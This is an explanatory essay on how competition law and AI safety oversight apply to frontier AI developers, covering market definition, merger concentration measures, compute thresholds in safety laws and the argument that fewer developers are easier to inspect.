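# Competition policy and AI safety oversight: judging mergers, agreements, remedies and rules for frontier AI developers

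## What competition policy and safety oversight each ask of AI developers

Competition policy, which Americans call antitrust, is the law and practice that protect rivalry between firms. AI safety oversight is younger and less settled. It covers the tests, reports, inspections and powers of refusal that governments, sometimes with outside experts, use to try to keep AI developers from releasing systems that could do serious harm. Both now affect the same few companies, which build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Competition authorities would like there to be more of these companies. One view in AI safety is that it is better to have only a few, because they are easier to watch and have less reason to hurry. Anyone deciding whether to allow a merger or agreement between two developers may have to weigh both considerations.

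### The branches of competition law and their enforcers

Competition law has three branches. The first bars competitors from making agreements, known as horizontal agreements, on matters they would otherwise compete over, such as prices or who serves which customers. The second applies when a strong firm acting alone shuts rivals out instead of outcompeting them. European lawyers call this abuse of a dominant position, and American lawyers call it monopolisation. The third is merger control, in which an authority predicts what a market would be like if two firms merged and can block the deal or attach conditions before any harm occurs.

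In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 is the basis for the rules on agreements and monopolisation. The main rule on mergers comes from the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to these laws that the Supreme Court long ago interpreted the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade to cover only unreasonable ones. A few kinds of agreement, notably price-fixing, are illegal whatever their effects (the per se rule), while courts weigh most others case by case (the rule of reason).

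Being one of a few firms in a market is not unlawful in itself. If four developers remain at the frontier because the others ran out of money, they have broken no law by surviving. British law goes a little further, since the competition authority can investigate a whole market that seems not to be working and require the firms in it to take steps.

The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division share federal antitrust enforcement in the United States. They consult each other before opening an investigation, and only the Justice Department can obtain criminal penalties, which can reach $100 million or more for a company and ten years in prison for an individual. State attorneys general can sue too. But most antitrust suits come from businesses and individuals seeking damages, according to the FTC's guide to the enforcers, and the Clayton Act lets them claim three times their loss.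 There were 844 private cases in federal district courts in 2014, according to an older FTC paper, and yearly totals over the preceding decade ranged from under 500 to over 1,300. Even if an official assures AI developers that a safety agreement looks harmless, a customer who disagrees can still sue.

The FTC also enforces the law against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can pursue a developer over harm to users even when competition is not at issue. In September 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic on such grounds, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

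In the European Union, the Commission enforces all three branches. The European Commission's *What the EU does* lists them beside several other duties, including supervising "gatekeepers", large digital platforms that could use their market power harmfully. The gatekeeper rules, in the Digital Markets Act, apply in advance, before any offence has occurred. In a published extract from a September 2026 speech, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, defended that approach on the grounds that traditional enforcement could sometimes come late in such fast-moving markets.

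In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) handles most competition enforcement. The CMA (2014) says its powers come mainly from the Competition Act 1998, which covers agreements and abuse of dominance, and the Enterprise Act 2002, which covers mergers, market investigations and the criminal cartel offence. *Competition and Markets Authority* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes a newer power to set conduct rules for firms with "strategic market status", which the CMA gave to Apple and Google in October 2025.

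### Why the authorities want rivalry in AI

In its explanation of competition for consumers, the European Commission describes charging less as the simplest way for firms to win customers. Firms can also win them by making something better, or something that nobody else makes. The Commission estimates that its enforcement saved customers between €12 billion and €21 billion a year from 2012 to 2023. It was valuing its own work, by what it calls a relatively simple method, and the figure counts direct savings from its cases, so it offers little guidance on what an additional frontier developer would be worth.

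For AI, the argument for competition rests more on innovation than on price. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of AT&T, the former American telephone monopoly, whose laboratory invented the answering machine. AT&T kept the machine off the market because it feared the effect on its telephone business. A 1956 settlement forced the company to license more than 7,800 patents, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. Even by competition policy's own standards, though, more rivals are not always better. Corrigan concedes that monopoly profits had paid for AT&T's laboratory, and cites the well-known "inverted-U" finding that rivalry encourages firms to innovate up to a point, after which thin margins and quick imitators discourage them.

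The AT&T case also shows that the two fields can judge the same conduct differently. A competition authority considers it harmful for a firm to hold back a finished invention, while a safety overseer may sometimes want a developer to do so.

On 23 July 2024, officials who headed or spoke for the European Commission, the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC set out what the authorities wanted from AI companies in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). Foundation models are large models that others can adapt to many uses, and frontier models are the most capable of them. The signatories feared that a few companies would control the specialised chips, computing power, data and expert staff needed to build these models. They also feared that the large digital firms would extend their existing power into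 AI, for instance through their control of the channels by which AI products reach users. Finally, they worried that a major firm could use partnerships and investments to co-opt a challenger that might otherwise have threatened it.

The signatories set out three principles to address these risks. Fair dealing means that firms with market power do not use it to exclude others. Interoperability means that one firm's products can work with another's, and the signatories expected more of it to increase competition and innovation. Choice means that customers can pick among diverse products and are not locked in. Under this principle, the signatories also promised to closely examine investments that sidestep merger review. None of this was binding, and each authority still made its own decisions.

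The signatories did not mention AI safety. The nearest they came was to warn that they would closely scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security. A developer that cites safety as its reason for refusing a rival access should probably expect similar scrutiny.

Three months earlier, the CMA's update paper *AI Foundation Models* (2024) had called more bluntly for "sharp-edged competition", including between the largest incumbents, and for model developers to stay fully independent of one another. It argued this partly on grounds of resilience, since finance, healthcare and defence should not all depend on a handful of firms. That is a kind of safety argument for having many developers.

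The urgency comes partly from regret: competition officials admitted to Stucke and Ezrachi, as reported in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, that their agencies had missed or underrated the forces that let a few digital platforms take most of their markets. Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it. In their picture of a competitive AI industry, each layer, from chips to applications, would have several rivals, and no firm would operate in more than one layer. Few sizeable AI companies would meet that standard.

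New officials have since taken over the American and EU posts, and they disagree about regulation. In *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Slater, speaking for the Justice Department in September 2025, compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has called the EU's gatekeeper rules hostile to American firms. Ribera defends those rules and in June 2026 warned about dependence on "a handful of private actors", according to MLex (2026). But Slater and Ribera largely agree that AI markets should be open.

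### The safety argument in its simplest form

The argument for having few developers has two parts. First, an inspectorate of fixed size can examine three companies more closely than thirty, and is less likely to overlook one. Second, a developer with fewer rivals has less reason to cut its testing short for fear that another will launch first. Concentration-based governance is safety oversight that relies on only a few firms being able to build frontier models.

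Vipra and Korinek (2023) suggested in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that firms in a concentrated market may take fuller account of accidents and misuse, since competitive pressure might push them to deploy faster and spend less on safety research. They also warned that if the whole economy runs on one or two models, a flaw in one of them spreads everywhere, and that a dominant firm may gain undue influence over its own regulator.

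Vipra and Korinek expected the frontier to drift towards monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and running it costs little, but they did not recommend aiming for few firms either. They advised keeping the market open to challengers and regulating the leading developers somewhat as governments regulate public utilities. Ribera goes further and holds that competition in AI itself mitigates risk, according to the Law360 report *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

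### Where the two aims meet

Competition policy and safety oversight overlap on three issues: the number of developers, cooperation between developers, and safety rules that raise the cost of becoming a developer. A measure can affect any one of these without affecting the others.

Early in 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and other staff of Inflection AI, a smaller model developer, to lead a new consumer AI team. If the move ended Inflection's role as an independent rival, it reduced the number of developers by one without any agreement among the remaining developers or any new rule for newcomers.

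The reverse is true of cooperation. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow their AI development, as Law360 reported in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Whatever a court decides, an agreement like that removes none of the four developers and puts no duty on start-ups outside the group.

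Slater complained that only incumbents can afford to comply with safety rules. That could happen if, for example, a law required every frontier developer to buy $20 million of outside testing before each release. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend a thousandth of it on testing one release, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The law would immediately make entry harder, even though no developer had left the market and no rivals had made an agreement.

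These separations weaken over time. A costly rule may keep new firms out for years, leaving fewer developers than there would otherwise have been. Economists have long thought that a few firms can collude more easily than many. But these indirect effects are predictions, and each needs its own evidence.

### Few firms, and firms acting together

The most important distinction in practice is between concentration, meaning how many developers there are, and coordination, meaning what they may agree among themselves. An authority could block every merger in the industry and still let twenty developers run a joint testing scheme. It could also let two of the last three developers merge, then take the remaining two to court for agreeing on release dates. Mergers and agreements fall under different provisions of law, and agreements are easier to undo. Firms can write an end date into an agreement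 or withdraw from it, but a merger puts staff, code and computing contracts into one company, and separating them again is slow.

Mergers and agreed slowdowns also address different safety problems. If there are too few inspectors, an agreed slowdown gives them more time but leaves them just as many companies to inspect. If developers are moving too fast, a merger helps only to the extent that the remaining firms choose to slow down, which the merger does not require. Two closely matched developers might well rush more than five with a clear leader. Evidence for one policy is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the other.

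A public dispute in autumn 2026 blurred this distinction. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked Washington for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. These requests are separate, and a government can grant either without the other. Regulation may raise the cost of entry, while an exemption concerns cooperation between companies. Companies can consistently want both, but Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, because firms hoping to protect their lead might also ask for both.

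In October the Trump administration dismissed the bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", in the words of a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The charge is that the exemption would limit the number of developers by keeping others out. Whether that is fair depends largely on the drafting. It would be fair if the exemption let incumbents set terms that newcomers had to meet but could not. But a slowdown that bound only the leading developers would give the others time to catch up. A senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, Law360 reported. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

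### The order of decisions

Anyone judging a measure of this kind has to start with definitions, because the firms that compete in a market may not be the ones a safety law needs to reach. They then have to examine the claim that fewer developers are easier to oversee, predict how rivalry changes what firms spend on safety, and check that prediction against the evidence. Without these steps, an authority cannot sensibly decide how much weight to give safety in a case.

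The legal analysis comes only after that. It starts with mergers, investments and cloud partnerships, because they can change how many independent developers there are. It then covers safety agreements between rivals, first under American law and then under European and British law, including the slowdown proposed in September 2026, which is a difficult case for those rules. It ends with the design of new measures: an exemption or official guidance for safety work, the separation of cloud, model and application businesses, duties to give rivals access, and safety rules that a new developer can afford to meet.

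## Defining the market and defining the frontier

Competition authorities decide which firms to count by asking which products customers would switch between. Safety laws mostly cover any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computation. The two methods produce different lists of companies, and some of the disagreement over whether AI is "concentrated" arises because people are counting different firms.

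### How an authority draws a market

A relevant market is the set of products and places that constrain one another's prices, within which an authority measures market power. Authorities usually find its boundaries with the SSNIP test, named after a "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price". The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a chapter of the merger guidelines it adopted with the FTC in 2023, describes the procedure. The authority imagines that one profit-seeking company is the only seller of a group of products. It holds the terms of everything outside the group fixed and works out whether that company would raise at least one of its prices, usually by 5%. If it would, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch to something outside the group, the group is too narrow, and the authority adds the next closest substitute and repeats the test.

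The imaginary company owns every product in the group, so if the group includes ChatGPT and Claude, it loses nothing when a user switches from one to the other. Matt Perault, a policy scholar who also consults for technology firms, argued that AI companies compete hard because users can switch chatbots easily and often put the same prompt to several. That is decent evidence that chatbots belong in one group, but it is little evidence of what users would do if every chatbot became more expensive at once.

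Economists often judge whether a price rise would be profitable by comparing the share of sales the seller could lose without earning less (the critical loss) with the share it would probably lose. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $20 a month and each costs $8 to serve. The margin is $12, or 60% of the price, and the seller earns $12,000 a month before fixed costs. If the price rises to $21, the margin becomes $13, and the seller needs 923 customers to earn about $12,000. The critical loss is therefore 77 customers, or 7.7%.

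More generally, let X be the price rise and M the margin, both as fractions of the original price. Each remaining sale now earns X + M where it used to earn M. The seller breaks even at a loss L for which (1 − L)(X + M) = M, and so:

critical loss = X / (X + M)

If a seller with a 60% margin raises its price by 5%, the rise is profitable only if it loses less than 5/65, or 7.7%, of its sales. A sole seller of closed models, which customers can use only through services that the developer controls, would therefore profit from the rise if it lost 4% of its sales, and closed models would be a market by themselves. If it lost 12%, mostly to open-weight models (whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run and alter them), the market would have to include those too.

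A fairly small group of customers willing to leave can thus protect everyone else. In *Recent Observations About Critical Loss Analysis*, the economist Barry Harris describes a merger between the only two hospitals in Poplar Bluff, Missouri. Their margins of 58% to 66% implied a critical loss of 7% to 8%. The hospitals showed that a larger share of patients than that had alternatives further away, and an appeals court ruled in their favour in 1999.

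Two other economists, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, objected to this kind of argument. They argued that a firm can usually keep a high margin only if its customers do not readily leave, so a high margin suggests that the predicted loss is also small. The American guidelines largely follow their reasoning. Harris replied that high margins may only cover fixed costs, and gave the example of takeaway restaurants, which have margins of roughly 80% and plenty of competition.

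Harris's reply is somewhat persuasive for AI. A developer has to recover the cost of training from what it earns above running costs, so it could make 60% on each query and still lose money overall. The margin is also open to dispute. If an accountant counted more of the developer's rented computing as a running cost and put the margin at 20%, the critical loss would rise from 7.7% to 20%, and a much narrower market would pass the test. Harris, Katz and Shapiro do agree that evidence of how customers respond is better than a presumption drawn from margins.

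### Free products and changing quality

Many people pay nothing for a chatbot, so a 5% increase would leave the price at zero. The 2023 guidelines address this by letting the imaginary company worsen any term of sale, including quality, features, service and innovative effort. An article on ProMarket explains that the 2010 guidelines had noted that their principles also covered non-price competition, while the 2023 version wrote this into the test itself. For example, a sole provider of free chatbots might add advertisements or halve the number of messages a user can send each day.

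Nobody knows, though, what a 5% cut in quality is, and the critical loss formula needs a price and a margin. An authority may have to rely on other evidence that the US Department of Justice accepts, such as signs that two firms respond to each other's launches, or that the industry treats a product as a separate business. The wider test is also awkward for safety, because a sole seller that released its next model six months late would probably be worsening its terms, even if it had spent that time on testing. Skipping the tests would have lowered quality too, but customers could react only if they noticed.

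Current prices can also distort the test. A seller with market power may already have raised its price to the point where customers are about to leave, in which case the test defines the market too broadly. American lawyers call this the Cellophane fallacy. AI may have the opposite problem. If investors are subsidising a service, customers may accept a 5% rise from its artificially low price but refuse the same rise from a price that covered its costs, so the test would define the market too narrowly. The guidelines let an authority start from the terms it expects without the merger, which helps if it can predict them.

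An industry can contain several valid markets. In the guidelines' example, a merger of all the world's food companies would harm competition in food, in cookies and in premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies, and harm in any one of these markets would be enough to make the merger illegal. An authority can also define a market around a group of customers if sellers can identify them and charge them more. Banks that need a model approved for confidential data might form such a market, even though the general public has many more options.

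### How courts and authorities have classed generative AI

A federal court in Washington had to consider what generative AI competes with in a case about internet search. Lima-Strong (2025) recalled in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that when the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, there was little sign that AI would matter to the outcome. In 2024 the court held that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. By the time the court considered remedies, chatbots had become the main new threat to search engines.

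In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) found that chatbots and search engines overlap only partly. People use both to look up information, but they also use chatbots to write text and code, and still use search engines to shop or find a particular website. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5% to 2%.

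Google argued that AI products were outside the relevant markets and should therefore be outside the remedies. Mehta disagreed, mainly because Google might otherwise extend its search dominance to AI. His ruling concerned how far a remedy may reach, so he did not need to hold that chatbots and search engines share a market, or that generative AI is a market of its own, and it would be a mistake to cite the ruling for either. The government had not claimed that chatbots and search engines were full substitutes. Tech Policy Press' *The Elephant in the Room in the Google Search Case* quotes an earlier filing in which the Justice Department called AI "not a substitute for general search".

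The two sides then spent months disputing what "GenAI Product" meant. Mehta settled the question on 5 December 2025 in a further opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). The government wanted the term to cover anything that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrow terms that might have left out some of its own products. Mehta started from the government's wording but limited it to products whose main functions include answering requests for information on a wide variety of topics. That definition covers a chatbot running on a small rented model, but probably not a very capable model sold only for writing software.

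Other authorities have defined markets differently. When the CMA reviewed Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection AI, it looked separately at foundation models and at the consumer chatbots built on them (CMA, *Summary of phase 1 decision*). It assessed both worldwide (Mondaq, *CMA Microsoft's Acquisition of Inflection*). Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), issued an interim order during its investigation requiring Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that threatened to shut out rival chatbots, and referred to an "AI Chatbot services market".

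The AGCM also feared that users could become locked in to Meta's assistant, because its answers seemed to become more useful as it gathered information about them. Perault had argued that switching was easy partly because chatbots stored little beyond past prompts. If the AGCM is right about how assistants develop, that argument will weaken, and an authority might later define narrower markets than it would now.

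### How safety laws draw the frontier

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a safety law applies to a model or its developer. Current laws set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities may become apparent only afterwards.

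The EU's AI Act uses the lower figure. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring it under the rules for systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria for designation include how many business users the model has in the EU, which is evidence of commercial reach that a competition lawyer would recognise.

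California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer from the time training begins. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

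The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 relied on how much a developer had spent on computing. It also covered some models made by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities). Amendments agreed with the governor brought the Act close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

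The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would override parts of both state laws. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a "frontier developer", whatever its revenue. A second tier would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, and a third at $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures. Roughly five companies would be in the top tier. An earlier draft used revenue alone, so a well-funded company with nothing on sale could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations under the bill.

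A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train is therefore above the EU threshold but below California's. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more developers exceed them, so the legal definition of the frontier can come to include many companies some way behind the leaders, even while the number of leaders is falling. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and a California agency must recommend updates each year. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would allow its threshold to rise.

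### Where the lists part company

Buyers group models by what the models can do for them, which has no fixed relation to danger. A hospital that wants its notes summarised may find a small, cheap model as good as a frontier one, so for that customer the two are close substitutes. A specialised biology model could help someone make a pathogen without competing with anything the hospital would buy. It would also fall outside all four laws if it were too specialised to count as general-purpose, so compute thresholds do not match hazard exactly either.

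Market share also doesn't account for unreleased models. A company with no sales has no market share, yet the most capable model at a given time may be one that its developer still uses only in-house. California's law covers models in training and requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend such use. The EU's definition is narrower because it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

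Merger law can partly account for unreleased models. When a merger might weaken the incentive to innovate, the US Department of Justice may define a market around products that do not exist yet. An appeals court accepted such a market in a case involving the gene-sequencing company Illumina. Two laboratories racing to launch similar models could therefore be rivals before either had sold anything. A laboratory that never meant to sell its model would be hard to fit into any market.

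The lists also differ because of geography. The CMA assessed competition in AI worldwide, but a safety law binds only the companies that a government can reach. The EU's rules formally apply to any developer that places models on the EU market, wherever it is based. But a Chinese developer with no office, staff or bank account in Europe may restrain prices there and still have little reason to fear a European fine. A market can also be narrower than worldwide. If a government barred its own departments from using Chinese models, a seller could charge those departments more than its other customers.

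The mismatch is probably greatest for open-weight models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that the market for frontier models is only part of the market for advanced AI. They count three or perhaps four companies at the frontier, but many others, including DeepSeek and Qwen, regularly publish models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. These models cost far less to train and many are free, so a buyer who can wait six months has a strong bargaining position.

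The SSNIP test would measure how many buyers can wait. Goldstein and Salib cite an MIT article on why open models are not more widely used, given their benefits. A company paying for help with difficult software may not accept an older model at any price.

The same models are the hardest for a safety authority to control. A government can impose duties on a developer before publication, but afterwards anyone can copy the parameters and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that used distillation or training methods that need less compute may never have crossed a compute threshold.

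### One merger in two markets

American authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal firms. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab.

The thresholds are in the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. The FTC and the Justice Department kept these guidelines under the second Trump administration, mainly for stability, according to The Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights*.

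The guidelines do not bind judges, but Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts have cited them most prominently for this presumption. The 30% test has weaker support than the figure alone suggests, because the 1963 Supreme Court case behind it involved a rise in market concentration of roughly 600 points.

In an invented industry, four developers of closed models, A, B, C and D, have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and C wants to buy D. Ten other companies publish open-weight models and sell access to them. If customers would readily switch to these models, the market is twice as large, the shares of A, B, C and D halve, and each of the ten has 5%.

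| | Closed models only | Closed and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Shares before the merger | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 20, 15, 10, 5, and ten rivals with 5 each |
| HHI before | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Rise caused by the merger | 400 | 100 |
| HHI after | 3,400 | 1,100 |
| Merged firm's share | 30% | 15% |
| Presumed illegal? | Yes | No |

In the narrow market, the merger fails the first test by a wide margin. It passes the second only because the merged firm's share is exactly 30%, and the threshold is more than 30%. In the wide market, it passes both tests because the HHI rises by exactly 100, and both require a rise of more than 100. The HHI there is also far below 1,800.

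C's lawyers would prefer the second column. But they cannot win just by showing that open-weight models compete with closed ones, because a narrow market can be valid inside a wide one. They need to show that the narrow market is invalid, for example because a sole seller of closed models with a 60% margin would lose more than 7.7% of its sales after a 5% price rise.

If the same four closed developers together earned $2 billion a year, in proportion to their market shares, and each had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, all four would be frontier developers under California's safety law. A, with $800 million, and B, with $600 million, would be large enough for the heavier duties. C, with $400 million, and D, with $200 million, would be too small separately but large enough together. Their merger would reduce the number of frontier developers from four to three and, once the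 combined revenue had counted for a calendar year, increase the number with heavier duties from two to three.

If each of the ten open-weight developers had used 5 × 10^25 operations, they would all be on the EU's list, assuming they offered their models there, but not on California's. The EU's count would fall from fourteen to thirteen. A fifth closed developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and sold nothing would be on California's list but would have no share of either market.

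Even once a market is defined, concentration figures need care, because high shares can coexist with strong competition for a while, particularly in a young industry. Mehta's opinion cites OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. That share alone would put the HHI above 7,200. Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025 put ChatGPT's share at about 71% among the six services listed, which gives an HHI of around 5,250. Both HHI figures are far above the 1,800 threshold. Yet Mehta called generative AI "highly competitive", citing new entrants, ample capital and constant changes in who had the best product.

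### Telling when a dispute is about definitions

If one adviser warns that four firms control AI and another replies that the field is crowded, it helps for each to list the firms they mean. Each can then check whether using the other's list would change their conclusion. If it would, they disagree about definitions, and more data on the industry will not settle the matter. They need to decide what the list is for. An official reviewing a merger needs to know which firms customers could turn to, while an official hiring inspectors needs to know which firms' models could do serious harm.

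It can also help to imagine the industry without a particular firm. If one of the ten open-weight developers disappeared, prices might rise a little, but a Californian inspector would have just as much work. The inspector would have one fewer company to visit if the laboratory that sells nothing disappeared, though customers would notice no difference. An argument that relies on either firm may therefore be sound when defining the market or the frontier, but irrelevant when defining the other.

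The December 2025 dispute over "GenAI Product" was almost purely about definition, since both sides were working from the same ruling and the same facts. Goldstein and Salib's disagreement with the scholars who see AI as a natural monopoly is only partly about definition. They define the market differently, with one side looking mainly at the frontier and the other at everything close behind it. But even if they agreed on the market definition, they would still disagree about whether developers behind the frontier can keep up.

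## Testing the claim that fewer developers are easier to oversee

The argument for concentration-based governance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a few firms can reach the frontier.
2. This will last long enough to matter.
3. A few firms are easier to inspect, and to hold to their obligations, than many.
4. So governments should not add to their number.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A small group of developers might be easier to inspect than a large one and still be more dangerous, or worse for the public in other ways. The argument needs a further premise, that better oversight is worth more than what the public loses by having fewer rivals. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because it could mean declining to subsidise a fifth developer or stopping one from entering, which are quite different policies.

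### Why training costs favour a few large firms

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and each answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that sells 100 billion answers before the model becomes obsolete spends two cents on each, including training. One that sells 10 billion spends eleven cents, so the larger developer can profit at prices that would bankrupt the smaller one. Economists call this an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because a developer can use the same model to check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice instead of training a new one for each industry.

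Vipra and Korinek predicted a drift towards monopoly in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. They meant a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. They softened the claim as the market changed. In the version they presented in April 2024, they predicted "a tendency towards concentration". That November, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they described "fierce competition" and wrote only that economies of scale and scope may lead to more concentration in future.

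By then, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers, the top model's expected win rate against the fourth was only about 58%. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months one of its models ranked third.

Frontier training had not become cheaper during those fourteen months, but more firms were willing to pay for it, so high fixed costs were a poor guide to the number of competitors in the short run. They may be a better guide in the long run. Korinek and Vipra point out that in many digital platform markets, firms competed at a loss for years before a shake-out left one or a few survivors. As models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and they consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

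Goldstein and Salib, writing in 2026, think the market is easily large enough. They compare a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the $13 billion or more in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025, and estimate that answering users' queries cost perhaps $5 billion. This comparison makes entry look easier than it is, because a developer also has to pay for research and for its next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies are losing money, and attribute the losses mainly to such investment. A newcomer would need to make similar investments without OpenAI's revenue.

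The two pairs of authors disagree less about network effects, which helped to make social media so concentrated. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, whereas a chatbot hardly improves when another person subscribes. Developers can train on what users type, but Goldstein and Salib argue that this now matters little, because models improve mainly by practising on problems with answers that a computer can check.

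The premise that few firms can reach the frontier is therefore roughly true today, even by Goldstein and Salib's count. But a small number of firms can still compete intensely. In August 2026 Ferguson, the FTC's chair, called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw bigger competitive risks in the chips, power and construction that developers need.

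### How long a lead lasts

Goldstein and Salib base their case mostly on "fast followers", the firms just behind the frontier. They give two reasons why these firms can keep up cheaply. First, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Second, performance improves slowly with extra computation, according to a power law, so a developer that uses much less computation gets a model that is only slightly worse. If errors were inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of 0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation would make only 12% more errors.

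The main example given of a developer catching up at low cost is V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. DeepSeek put its training cost at just over $5 million, while GPT-4, a much weaker model, had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made V3 possible. GPT-4 was also about 21 months old by then, so the comparison does not show that a developer can stay six months behind the leader for a twentieth of the price.

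A rough calculation suggests what it would cost to stay six months behind the leader. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for frontier models triples each year. At that rate, the best model of six months ago cost about 58% as much to train as today's best model. Falling costs over those six months reduce the price of matching the older model to about 59% of the original, which is roughly a third of what the leader is spending now. But the follower's bill also triples every year, unless it can save money in some other way, such as by distillation. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that following is much cheaper than leading, but they are too confident that it will stay affordable "indefinitely".

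So far, followers have been catching up. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meserole testified in 2026 that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports this testimony and a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the gap in cyber abilities between closed and open-weight models had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

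The Forum's members want more freedom to work together against distillation, so they have a reason to emphasise how much of their lead they have lost. The institute has no such interest, but its figures are similar, as is Goldstein and Salib's estimate of six months. All these figures may understate the leaders' advantage. A follower can match a leader on common tests without having the same breadth of ability, and outsiders mostly compare released models, while the leaders have stronger ones in-house.

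Those in-house models are the best reason to think that leads could grow again. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster and gradually extends its lead. When they wrote, Google had recently announced that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the possibility deserves more weight than it did in 2024. A strong enough loop might leave only one developer at the frontier.

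Whether a lead of about five months is "long enough to matter" depends on the danger. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to help an amateur make a pathogen in January. If followers match it by June, and some of them publish their models' parameters, an authority that watches only the leaders has gained five months to prepare defences, but not lasting control. Other dangers come from a system more capable than anything its overseers have, which only the leaders can build at any given time. Watching a few firms may be enough for these dangers even if leads are short, although the authority has to notice when the leaders change.

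### Sixty inspectors

Suppose a safety authority has 60 inspectors. It can assign 15 to each developer if there are 4, but only 3 to each if there are 20. Suppose also that every developer has a 2% chance of a serious lapse each year, such as letting criminals steal a dangerous model, and that one developer's lapse makes another's no more or less likely. The chance that n developers all avoid a lapse is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, so:

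chance of at least one lapse = 1 − 0.98^n

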